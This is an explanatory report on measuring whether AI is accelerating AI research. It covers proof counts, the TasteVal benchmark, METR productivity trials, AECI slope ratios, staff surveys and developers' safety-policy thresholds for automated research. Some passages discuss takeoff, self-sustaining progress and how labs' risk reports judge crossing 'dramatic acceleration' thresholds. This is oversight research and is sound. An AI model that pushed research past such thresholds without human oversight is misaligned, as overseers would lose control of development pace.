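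A result's fame can be far out of proportion to its measured size. October's improvement to the Fourier transform broke a barrier from the 1960s, but ignoring constant factors, it reduces the number of steps for a billion inputs by less than one part in a trillion. The Unique Games Conjecture does not affect any of the older lists, because Subhash Khot stated it in 2002, after they were compiled.

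These results also bear on why fields differ. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says that the average October result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive consumer service. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost about the same, OpenAI would have spent $0.4 million to $4 million on the roughly 4,000 problems it tried. That is much less than the sum pledged for vulnerabilities, so better models probably mattered more than larger budgets. Secrecy also affected at least the timing, because hundreds of results became public on one day. Aaronson is virtually certain that AI companies are holding back major results in cryptography.

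The proofs don't affect the nanoGPT, CIFAR-10 or Stockfish series. A proof needs no experiments and a computer can check it, whereas most improvements to AI training need tests on real hardware. Rapid progress in mathematics is therefore stronger evidence about what AI can do than about how fast AI research is moving.

### Can a few famous results establish a rate?

Three Millennium Prize Problems have been solved in 26 years, two of them within about three months of each other. If the three solutions had come at random times over that period, two would be that close together about 6% of the time, so the dates alone are only weak evidence that anything changed. The case for acceleration is still overwhelming, because the same kind of AI solved those two problems and hundreds of others in the same few months, and people had tried and failed for years to solve most of the others.

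Two solutions in three months are too few to measure the size of the acceleration, since they are compatible with any rate from about 1 to 29 a year. At most four problems on the list remain, so it will run out before it can show whether autumn 2026 was a one-time jump, a lasting faster pace or the start of a takeoff.

Longer lists would help only if the events on them were independent and well dated. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, on 23 November. *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that by early October three computer scientists had rushed out a result after hearing rumours of an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Competition and publicity determine such dates as much as the pace of research does. A monthly chart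 of solved problems would show an enormous spike in October, when OpenAI chose to publish.

For some questions, a series of partial results measures progress better than a list of complete solutions. Before August 2026, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line, as the Riemann hypothesis requires. Anthropic reported in August that an unreleased version of Claude had raised this to 67.2%, and the November proof covers all of them. The proven share rose quickly, but like the matrix exponent, this series has reached its limit.

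Expert judgements of importance also drift. Aaronson mentions a recent quantum computing theorem, proved by a researcher with AI help, that would have been among the year's best complexity results as recently as 2025. In November 2026 it barely attracted notice. An annual count of "major results" could stay flat during a large acceleration because the standard for inclusion keeps rising.

Calculating a success rate also requires a count of failures. When OpenAI announced ten earlier solutions in August, Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many problems its model failed to solve. The October release was more informative. OpenAI tried roughly 4,000 problems, and its manuscripts cover 9% of them and fully solve about 6%, before subtracting three that it withdrew within a day. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier announcement gave a success rate of 45%, so the figure depends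 heavily on the choice of problems. The number of solutions can also grow simply because a company tries more problems.

If each new model were given the same unsolved problems and the same computing budget, a rise in the share solved would reflect better AI rather than more attempts. That share could be tracked over time, although someone would have to keep adding problems of similar difficulty as the old ones were solved.

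## Controlled tests of research skill and of developer speed

A controlled test fixes the tasks, tools and working time, and changes only who does the work. Old and new models attempt the same tasks, so a bend in the trend can't come from a changing mix of tests, as it might have in the ECI and the time horizon. People also attempt the tasks under the same limits, so model scores can be compared with human scores, which a trend of scores by release date doesn't allow. If access to AI is assigned at random, the test can also show AI's effect, because nothing else differs systematically between the groups.

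### TasteVal

Research taste is the skill of picking good problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models design and interpret experiments when someone else has picked the problem. It uses eight AI research tasks on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks unpublished so that no model can train on the answers.

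The model under test describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results. The model then designs the next experiment, and continues until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. The coding agent is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a better score can't come from better programming.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same coding agent and the same budgets. Each expert first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the subject, and none could use AI to design experiments. The best human attempt at each task became the expert baseline. Twenty models released between 2023 and 2026 then attempted the tasks, six times each. The main score is

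compute multiplier = compute the expert needs to reach a result ÷ compute the model needs to reach it

Two runs rarely end with the same result, so the comparison uses the time each took to reach the weaker run's final result. If a model needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40, its multiplier is 2. If it needs 40 hours to reach its best result, and the expert passed that result after 4, its multiplier is 0.1. Jaffe and Sherburn compare very weak and very strong models with a reference model closer to their own level, then convert the result into a multiplier relative to the expert.

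Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

The multiplier has grown faster since 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. It doubled every 14.0 months before then (95% interval 6.6 to 54) and has doubled every 3.0 months since (1.7 to 5.0). Jaffe and Sherburn located the break by running a Chow test at every release date that left at least three models on each side. The GPT-5.2 date gave the largest F statistic, 26.5. To allow for having tested many dates, they repeated the search on 3,000 resampled series with no break, and fewer than one in a thousand gave an F that large.

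The intervals don't overlap, even though the second one allows for uncertainty about the date. A jump in level would also raise F, but a fit that forced the two lines to meet still gave a doubling time of about 2.5 months after the break. The date is less certain, because resampling the tasks and runs put the break at GPT-5.2 in only 48% of cases and mostly at nearby releases in the rest. The estimate of the earlier pace also depends on only six models.

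### The same runs scored by final result

Jaffe and Sherburn also scored the same runs by their final result, regardless of how much compute the model used. On this scale, a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the expert's final result scores 1. The models' scores doubled every 14.6 months (95% interval 8.4 to 29.8) over the whole period, with no significant acceleration. The largest F (7.2) again occurred at GPT-5.2, but 12% of series without a break produced one at least as large.

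| Model | Compute multiplier | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier rose about tenfold and the final result about threefold. From GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose another eightfold, but the final result rose only 1.6-fold.

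Opus 5.5 needed less than half the expert's compute to match the expert's final result, yet with the full budget it finished only 14% ahead. The likely reason is that work on a fixed task brings diminishing returns. If experts make most of their progress early, a small difference between two late results can represent many hours of work.

A hypothetical example shows how this can create a break. Suppose the gap between an expert's result and the best possible one halves every seven hours, and each new model's final result is 20% better than the last one's, until the fifth model ties with the expert. The expert would have matched the five models' final results after about 6.5, 8.5, 11.5, 17 and 40 hours. The compute multiplier therefore rises by about a third at each of the first two steps and by about half at the third, then more than doubles at the last, even though the models' results improve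 by 20% each time.

When Jaffe and Sherburn cut the runs off earlier, where progress is probably less flat, the two scores moved closer together, which fits this explanation. The compute multiplier's doubling time after the break got longer, while the final result's fell from 14.6 months to 10.5 with a five-hour budget. But with any budget of ten hours or more, the multiplier still doubled at least once every five months after the break, so diminishing returns may not explain all of the acceleration.

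Both scores are useful, but for different questions. Reaching the same result with half the compute is a real gain for a developer short of chips, even if spending the saved compute would improve the result only slightly. The final score is more relevant to someone who wants to know how good the results are getting. Anyone claiming a break should therefore say which quantity sped up, and the claim is more convincing if the break also appears in another reasonable score of the same runs. The final results show no significant break, but their pace may still have changed, since a test on 17 models could easily miss a moderate change.

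The public ECI trend also doesn't show the break; it stayed straight through December 2025. When Jaffe and Sherburn plotted the compute multiplier against ECI scores instead of dates, the multiplier doubled every 15.7 points before GPT-5.2 and every 4.6 points afterwards. Either models began gaining research skill faster than general capability, or the choice of score makes it look that way.

### What a clean task leaves out

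Every TasteVal task has a quick and reliable measure of success, which real research often lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule from two models on four tasks. The models' multipliers fell to 49% and 40% of their usual values, though with only four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. Both models lost a similar share, which suggests that progress on messier tasks starts from a lower level but gives no sign that it is slower.

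The models' successes also came from competent use of known methods. An AI grader sorted 540 of their final submissions by novelty, and none contained a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, so 40 hours on a single chip may not be enough to invent new methods.

Choosing a research problem is harder to test. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared AI research proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Political science is a very different field from AI research, but the result suggests that problem selection could lag behind the skills that TasteVal measures.

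Jaffe and Sherburn applied their faster trend to the question of takeoff by adding it to the feedback model of Cunningham and colleagues, which leaves out research taste. If the multiplier doubles every 4.6 ECI points, each point makes experiment compute about 16% more productive. Progress would then sustain itself under most plausible assumptions if AI directed all experiments and developers spent nothing on human researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would sustain itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations. The results depend heavily on the post-break trend, because at the earlier pace each ECI point would add only about 4.5%.

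### Felt and measured speed

TasteVal compares AI with people, but most research in 2026 still combines the two. A randomised trial can measure how much faster people work when they have AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for METR with 16 developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, both among the leading models in early 2025.

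| Source | Change in working time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The 95% interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. A developer who thinks a job took 80% of the usual time when it took 119% overestimates their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

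These developers were reasonably good at judging how long a task would take, but they misjudged the effect of AI. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, whether or not they could use AI. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking AI output or doing nothing on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

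The gap is a good reason to be careful with surveys in which laboratory staff estimate their own speed. But it can't be used to correct those estimates, because it comes from 16 people using tools that are now well over a year out of date.

Earlier trials had found that AI made developers faster, but many used small artificial tasks. In one, which found a 56% speedup, developers built a very simple web server. Others counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted. Such counts can be misleading. In Becker and colleagues' trial, developers using AI wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, so a count of lines would have suggested a large gain even though the tasks took longer. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the list of tasks before the coin flip.

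The trial was deliberately hard for AI. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict quality standards, and the developers already knew them well. Becker and colleagues found evidence that the projects' size and the developers' familiarity with them both contributed to the slowdown. They expected that AI could still help a lot with small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models might speed up even these developers.

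### Missing tasks in the second trial

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded that the trial's data were unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

The raw results lean towards a speedup. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

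Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them but doesn't help with the other six. AI saves 20% of the total time. If the developer holds back three of the four tasks on which AI helps, the trial includes only seven tasks and measures a saving of 7%. The more useful AI becomes, the more such tasks developers are likely to hold back, so a series of trials like this could show a flat trend while the real benefit kept growing.

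A reanalysis supports this concern. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% across the sample, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save substantial time, and 25% for the most accelerated developer. If the withheld tasks resembled those where developers expected large savings, the true average speedup was higher than the trial showed.

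METR (2026) also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers more selective. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran AI agents in the background while working on something else, so they found it hard to report how long a task had taken. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more.

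### Later trials

An experiment can avoid the problem of missing tasks by giving everyone AI and varying only the model. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active work to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

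People were assigned models at random, so this is direct evidence that a newer model can make people faster at a piece of AI research. It doesn't measure the gain over working without AI. The figure is also a ratio of times to the same result, like TasteVal's compute multiplier, so diminishing returns could make a modest difference in the final script look like a large speedup. The test also used a single optimisation task with an exact score, which is the kind of work AI does best.

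Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes the largest recent trial outside AI research, in which 400 social scientists got free access to Claude Code for two months, starting in March 2026. Six months later, they had started 14% more empirical projects than a control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months may be too short to finish a paper. The difference in AI use was also modest, since 42% of those with free access used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group.

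The same study shows why random assignment matters. Social scientists who had already chosen to use coding agents produced more research than those who hadn't. That comparison alone can't establish that the agents caused the difference, because productive researchers may be more likely to try new tools.

A trial that measures only the time to a first working version can also miss later drawbacks of AI help. In *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*, PPC Land describes an Anthropic trial in which 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. Those with AI were only marginally faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for those without it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found a similar pattern with coding agents. Participants did better on their first task but understood the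 code less well, and they did no better when they had to extend it.

### From one task to a whole laboratory

A well-run randomised trial can establish that a tool changed how fast certain people did certain tasks. The effect on a laboratory's pace also depends on the rest of the work. If a new model makes a researcher 1.8 times as fast at tasks that take up 40% of their time, and nothing else changes, the researcher works only about 1.2 times as fast overall.

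Software development provides evidence of how strongly such gains can shrink. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers as they adopted successive AI tools, and compared them with similar developers one year earlier. This isn't a randomised trial, so some of the difference could come from who chose to adopt the tools and when. The combined increase after adopting all three generations of tools was

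- 180% in commits, the bundles of code changes that developers record
- 50% in the number of projects they worked on
- 30% in software releases

The pattern suggests that people who review and release code became the bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human work that follows it. In the equal-weight formula used earlier for research labour and compute, that value would limit total output to about 1.26 times its starting level, however productive AI became. The example shows how a large effect on one stage can have a small effect on the whole process, although software releases are not AI research and AI may eventually take over the review as well.

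Even a trial inside a laboratory could mismeasure AI's effect on the laboratory as a whole. Researchers with better AI might run more experiments on a shared cluster, leaving colleagues in the control group waiting longer for chips. The trial would then overstate the gain, because part of the difference between the groups would come from slowing down the control group. If the control group instead reused code and discoveries from the group with better AI, the trial would understate the gain.

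Trials also take time, and AI tools keep changing in the meantime. METR's second set of results, published in February 2026, covered tools from the previous autumn. Showing that the benefit of AI was accelerating would require several comparable trials in a row, each precise enough to distinguish one year's benefit from the next.

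## What AI developers measure and publish about their own pace

Controlled trials cover a few tasks at a time, while a developer can observe its whole research operation, including models it never releases. The largest developers also have a reason to track their own pace, because their safety policies contain thresholds for AI speeding up or taking over research.

### The official thresholds

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has two alternative tests. Anthropic meets the first if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It meets the second, "dramatic acceleration", if "we observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities" and "it is plausible that this doubling is substantially attributable to the automation of research" or engineering. The second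 test also requires that continuing the trend seem likely to bring further acceleration.

Doubling the pace of progress means making two years of normal progress in one year. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in one year. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the pace of progress. The new pace must be double both the rate the company would expect and the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three model generations, without significant help from AI.

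Part of the test is easy to meet, because a forecast is enough and AI's role only has to be plausible. The baseline is more open to dispute, because someone has to decide when AI began to contribute significantly and which earlier period was fastest. Anthropic's 2025 policy instead used a fixed baseline, the average growth between early 2018 and early 2024 in the effective training compute of the world's most capable model. That left less to dispute, but effective compute is much harder to measure than capability.

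OpenAI and Google DeepMind word their thresholds differently. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set a lower threshold at a model that helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would, relative to a 2024 baseline. The upper threshold is either a superhuman AI research scientist or a pace, sustained for several months, at which a new generation of models takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024. In its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind set one level at AI that has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, and another at AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at similar cost.

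| Threshold for pace | Speed-up required | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | 2 times | Capability scores for at least three generations before AI helped much, scores for newer models, and evidence about the cause |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 5 times, for several months | A definition of a model generation, and the dates on which each was ready |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Substantial", with no number | A long historical series, and evidence about the cause |

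A company that doubled its pace would meet Anthropic's condition on speed but fall far short of OpenAI's. People could disagree about whether it met Google DeepMind's.

### AECI and the slope ratio

Anthropic's main evidence about its pace is AECI, its internal version of the ECI. Because AECI includes the company's own benchmarks and unreleased models, its scores aren't directly comparable with public ECI scores. In its system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models, Anthropic picks a model as the break point and calculates the slope ratio.

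The measured change in slope depends heavily on where the break is placed. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86, with the break at Claude Opus 4.5. With the break at Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28.

A little arithmetic shows why. Anthropic's data from that spring put the old trend at about 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it, which is about five months of progress. If the new line simply runs from the old trend at the break to the newest model, then

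slope ratio = 1 + e / (b × T)

where e is the newest model's distance above the old trend, b is the old slope and T is the time since the break. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the trend.

| Time since the break | Ratio for a model 5.8 points above trend | Ratio for a model 1.0 point above trend |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 3.6 | 1.4 |
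| 4.5 months | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 1.4 | 1.1 |

The first two rows correspond roughly to breaks at Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5. Soon after a break, T is so small that almost any good model produces a large ratio.

Mythos Preview's score alone could not show whether the pace of improvement had doubled at Opus 4.5 or scores had jumped once and then continued at the old pace. A doubled pace would put a model released in early April about 5.0 points above the old trend, and a one-time jump would put it 5.8 points above. That difference is smaller than the usual error in a single score. By October 2026, a doubled pace would put new models about 12 points above the old trend, while the jump would still leave them 5.8 above, a larger difference than ordinary noise would explain.

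Neither account fits Opus 4.7, which supports the view that most of Mythos Preview's lead came from its larger size. If so, Opus 4.7 was the better measure of the pace of research. Release dates also make the comparison less precise. If Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the announcement, dating it by internal use would put it 7.4 points above the trend instead of 5.8.

Anthropic also argued for discounting the jump because any AI that caused it would have been an earlier model, not the one under assessment. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rightly calls this reasoning backward. If weaker models had already sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up more.

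Later estimates were lower than the highest ones from April, then rose gradually. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the Opus 5.5 system card in September and about 1.7 times in a card for a Haiku model. METR's November analysis, which included newer unreleased models, gave an estimate of about 1.9 times.

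By the formula above, a single jump of 5.8 points would still produce a ratio of about 1.5 after ten months, so the one-time jump at Mythos Preview could explain the September figure. After a year, such a jump would produce a ratio of only 1.4, so an estimate of 1.9 points to a lasting change in slope. The comparison is imperfect because the set of models changed between estimates, but Anthropic's public ECI scores, which don't use internal benchmarks, show a break of similar size.

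None of these ratios is precise enough to test against a threshold of exactly 2. A new slope of 28.8 points a year is 1.9 times a baseline of 15.5 but 2.1 times a baseline of 13.6, and Anthropic's data have supported both baselines. Outsiders can't tell which baseline is better without the underlying scores.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's best-known figure is the eightfold rise in merged code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the baseline as 2021–2025 in the introduction and as 2024 further on, but the difference matters little. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, so any baseline within those years is the same. If output then rose steadily to 2.5 times that level by the end of 2025, including 2025 would raise the baseline by only about 15%.

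The quarterly figures are more informative because they show that growth slowed. Kwa lists code output per person as 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second quarter. Output grew 2.3-fold between the first two of these quarters and 1.4-fold between the last two.

Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift starts from how researchers divide their time. Suppose coding took a share β of it before AI, and AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest economic model (Cobb-Douglas), if code output rises by a factor M, then

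researcher uplift = M^β

With M = 8 and β = ½, the uplift is 2.83.

This model assumes that coding and other research work are moderately good substitutes. Kwa also tried other values of σ, the elasticity of substitution, here between coding and other work. For a coding speedup of g per hour and an uplift of U,

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

| σ | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
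|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes because two effects nearly cancel. If extra code is of little use without other work, researchers will spend less time coding, so an eightfold rise in output means AI must have made coding extremely fast, which frees a lot of time for other work. If extra code is very useful, researchers will spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speedup explains the same output. The cancellation is almost exact when M is near 7.4 (e²), so the result is this stable partly by luck. A σ of zero is also inconsistent with the data, because output could then have at most doubled.

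The uplift is far more sensitive to β. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people thought reasonable, and says a fuller analysis should vary it. The uplift is exactly 2 if coding took a third of researchers' time, and 1.7 if it took a quarter.

Most objections concern M, since a line of code in 2026 may be worth less than a line in 2024. With β at one half, the uplift stays above 2 only if useful code has risen at least fourfold. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers wrote about 1.83 times as many lines for comparable tasks when they could use AI (interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing the measured rise in code by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise. If AI also helps less with high-stakes code than with routine code, Kwa estimates an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

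Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, thinks the discount could be larger. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, real output has risen only about 2.5-fold, for an uplift of roughly 1.6. Kwa replies that AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output stood at 2.5 times the baseline, so longer code can't explain most of the later rise. That is a good answer to the concern about length, but it doesn't address value. As code gets easier to produce, people will make more dashboards and one-off tools, and some merged code goes into products rather than research. Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5 is reasonable if most of the new code is useful for research, which only Anthropic could check.

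### What staff say about their own speed

In March 2026, 130 members of Anthropic's research teams answered an informal poll on Slack. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Participation was voluntary, people chose from preset answers, and the question included an example of a 1.25-fold gain, which may have influenced them. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October the average answer was about 12 times for the company's strongest internal model. Staff voted in those polls with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

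"Four times as productive" can mean several things. Redwood Research separates four:

- *Serial uplift*: AI is as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, that many times faster.
- *Parallel uplift*: AI is as useful as having that many times more employees.
- *Speedup on current work*: this week's work would have taken that many times longer without AI.
- *Share of work done by AI*: for example, the fraction of code that AI wrote.

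Serial uplift is worth much more than parallel uplift of the same size, because extra people have to coordinate and can't always split a task. Speedup on current work can be far larger than either. For example, an engineer might spend half of an eight-hour day on work that AI doesn't help with and the other half making dashboards seven times faster than by hand. The day's work would take 32 hours without AI, so the speedup is fourfold. But if an hour of dashboard work by hand is worth only a fifth as much as an hour of the other work, the day's output is worth 1.2 times that of a normal day spent on the other work.

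In spring 2026, Redwood Research estimated with low confidence that serial uplift at Anthropic was about 1.55, and guessed that well-informed employees would also give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. It suggested that Anthropic publish the exact question and survey people who understand the definitions, or let a third party run the survey. These changes would take little effort and would help even if the answer remained uncertain.

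### From faster researchers to faster progress

Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of progress, so someone has to convert researcher uplift into it. Redwood Research assumes that better algorithms provide two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs the rest. It also assumes that algorithmic progress grows with serial uplift U to the power 0.55, if experiment compute doesn't change:

pace relative to no AI = ⅔ × U^0.55 + ⅓

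An uplift of 1.55 gives a pace of about 1.2, an uplift of 4 gives about 1.75, and an uplift of 12 would give 2.9. The uplift required to double the pace is very different in other models.

| Source | Researcher uplift needed for twice the pace |
|---|---|
| Kwa | 3.5 |
| Redwood Research | 5.3 |
| AI Futures Project's model, as Redwood Research reads it | About 8 |
| Cotra | 4 to 9 at first, about 10 after several months |
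| Anthropic, April 2026 | About 40 |

Kwa's figure is lower than Redwood's mainly because it covers only research and excludes the contribution of larger training runs. Cotra also considers diminishing returns, which mean AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace.

Anthropic's figure is the outlier. The company wrote that doubling the pace would take an uplift about ten times the fourfold gain in its poll, or about 40-fold. Redwood's formula gives that figure only if the exponent on labour is about 0.25. Redwood considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible, which give required uplifts from 21-fold down to 3.7-fold. Anthropic may have meant only that its poll would have to show a 40-fold gain before it believed the pace had doubled, but outsiders can't tell because it has not published a calculation.

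METR's estimate of a doubled pace seems to require an uplift of about 10, and Cotra finds it striking that this is so close to the 12 that staff reported in October. The match is weak support, because small changes in Cotra's assumptions would change the 10 a lot and the 12 comes from emoji votes. The criticism of the March poll by Redwood still holds, but Redwood's own estimate now looks too low. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher there, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's November estimate was much higher, though part of the gap may reflect how much the models improved between spring and autumn.

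### Tests that Anthropic repeats with every model

Anthropic also gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Because the starting code never changes, the models' results are directly comparable. But the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a speedup of real training.

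A second test concerns research judgment. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the human had chosen better. Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons and Mythos Preview 64%.

Researchers had chosen badly in all 129 of those moments, so a model could win often without having better judgment than the researchers. In 127 other moments where the human had chosen well, models won only about 20% of the time. The test is more useful for tracking change between models, although with so few cases a rise of 13 points is only about two standard errors if the two results are independent. It also uses one Claude model to grade others.

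*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that by August 2026 Anthropic's models had reached the ceiling of its best task-based tests of AI research. The company could no longer cite failure on these tests as evidence that its models were below the threshold, so it had to rely more on capability trends and staff judgments.

### The risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic weighs this evidence in periodic risk reports. In February 2026 it concluded that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* accepted the conclusion but found that the report did not support it.

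METR objected in particular to the staff survey, which had a small sample, coarse answer options, and a framing that made good estimates unlikely. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR pointed out a gap in the reasoning as well, because AI could dangerously speed up research long before it could do all of it. METR would probably have disagreed with the verdict on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public sign that the model was automating a whole field.

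In the second report, published on 14 August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low and wrote that AI was significantly speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

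METR was right that no indicator of AI progress can distinguish 1.97 from 2. If the errors were symmetrical, a central estimate of 1.97 would mean nearly even odds that the true value was above 2. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high lowers those odds, but not enough for a flat "not yet" to be a fair summary.

The public sentence also uses a slightly different measure from the threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes it as comparing the present pace with the pace without AI, whereas the policy compares the present pace with an earlier one. If progress would have slowed by a fifth without AI because ideas are getting harder to find, and AI doubles that slower pace, the company would be moving only 1.6 times as fast as before.

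The reports also go out of date quickly. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report covered events up to 15 July. METR's review came out on 5 November, 113 days after that cutoff. In that time, AECI would have risen by about 4 points at the old trend, and by more than 8 at twice that pace. By the time readers learned that the July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold, Anthropic probably had considerably stronger ones. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the report, but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote.

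In early November, Anthropic wrote in its stock market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, thinks METR's findings and the policy's wording show that Anthropic has already crossed it. The wording favours Cotra's view, since the policy requires only an observed or expected doubling and a plausible link to AI. Anthropic could still argue that its fastest earlier period was quicker than the average METR used as a baseline.

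### What other developers publish, and what would help

Other developers' figures are harder to convert into a pace. Google reported that AI generates half of its new code, and Anthropic put Claude's share of its merged code at more than 80% in May 2026. Such shares are hard to read as a trend because they can't exceed 100%. If people wrote as much code as before, a share of 50% would mean that total output had doubled, 80% that it had risen fivefold, and 90% tenfold. When the share is already high, a ten-point rise therefore implies a much larger increase in output, and small errors in deciding who wrote a line distort the estimate more.

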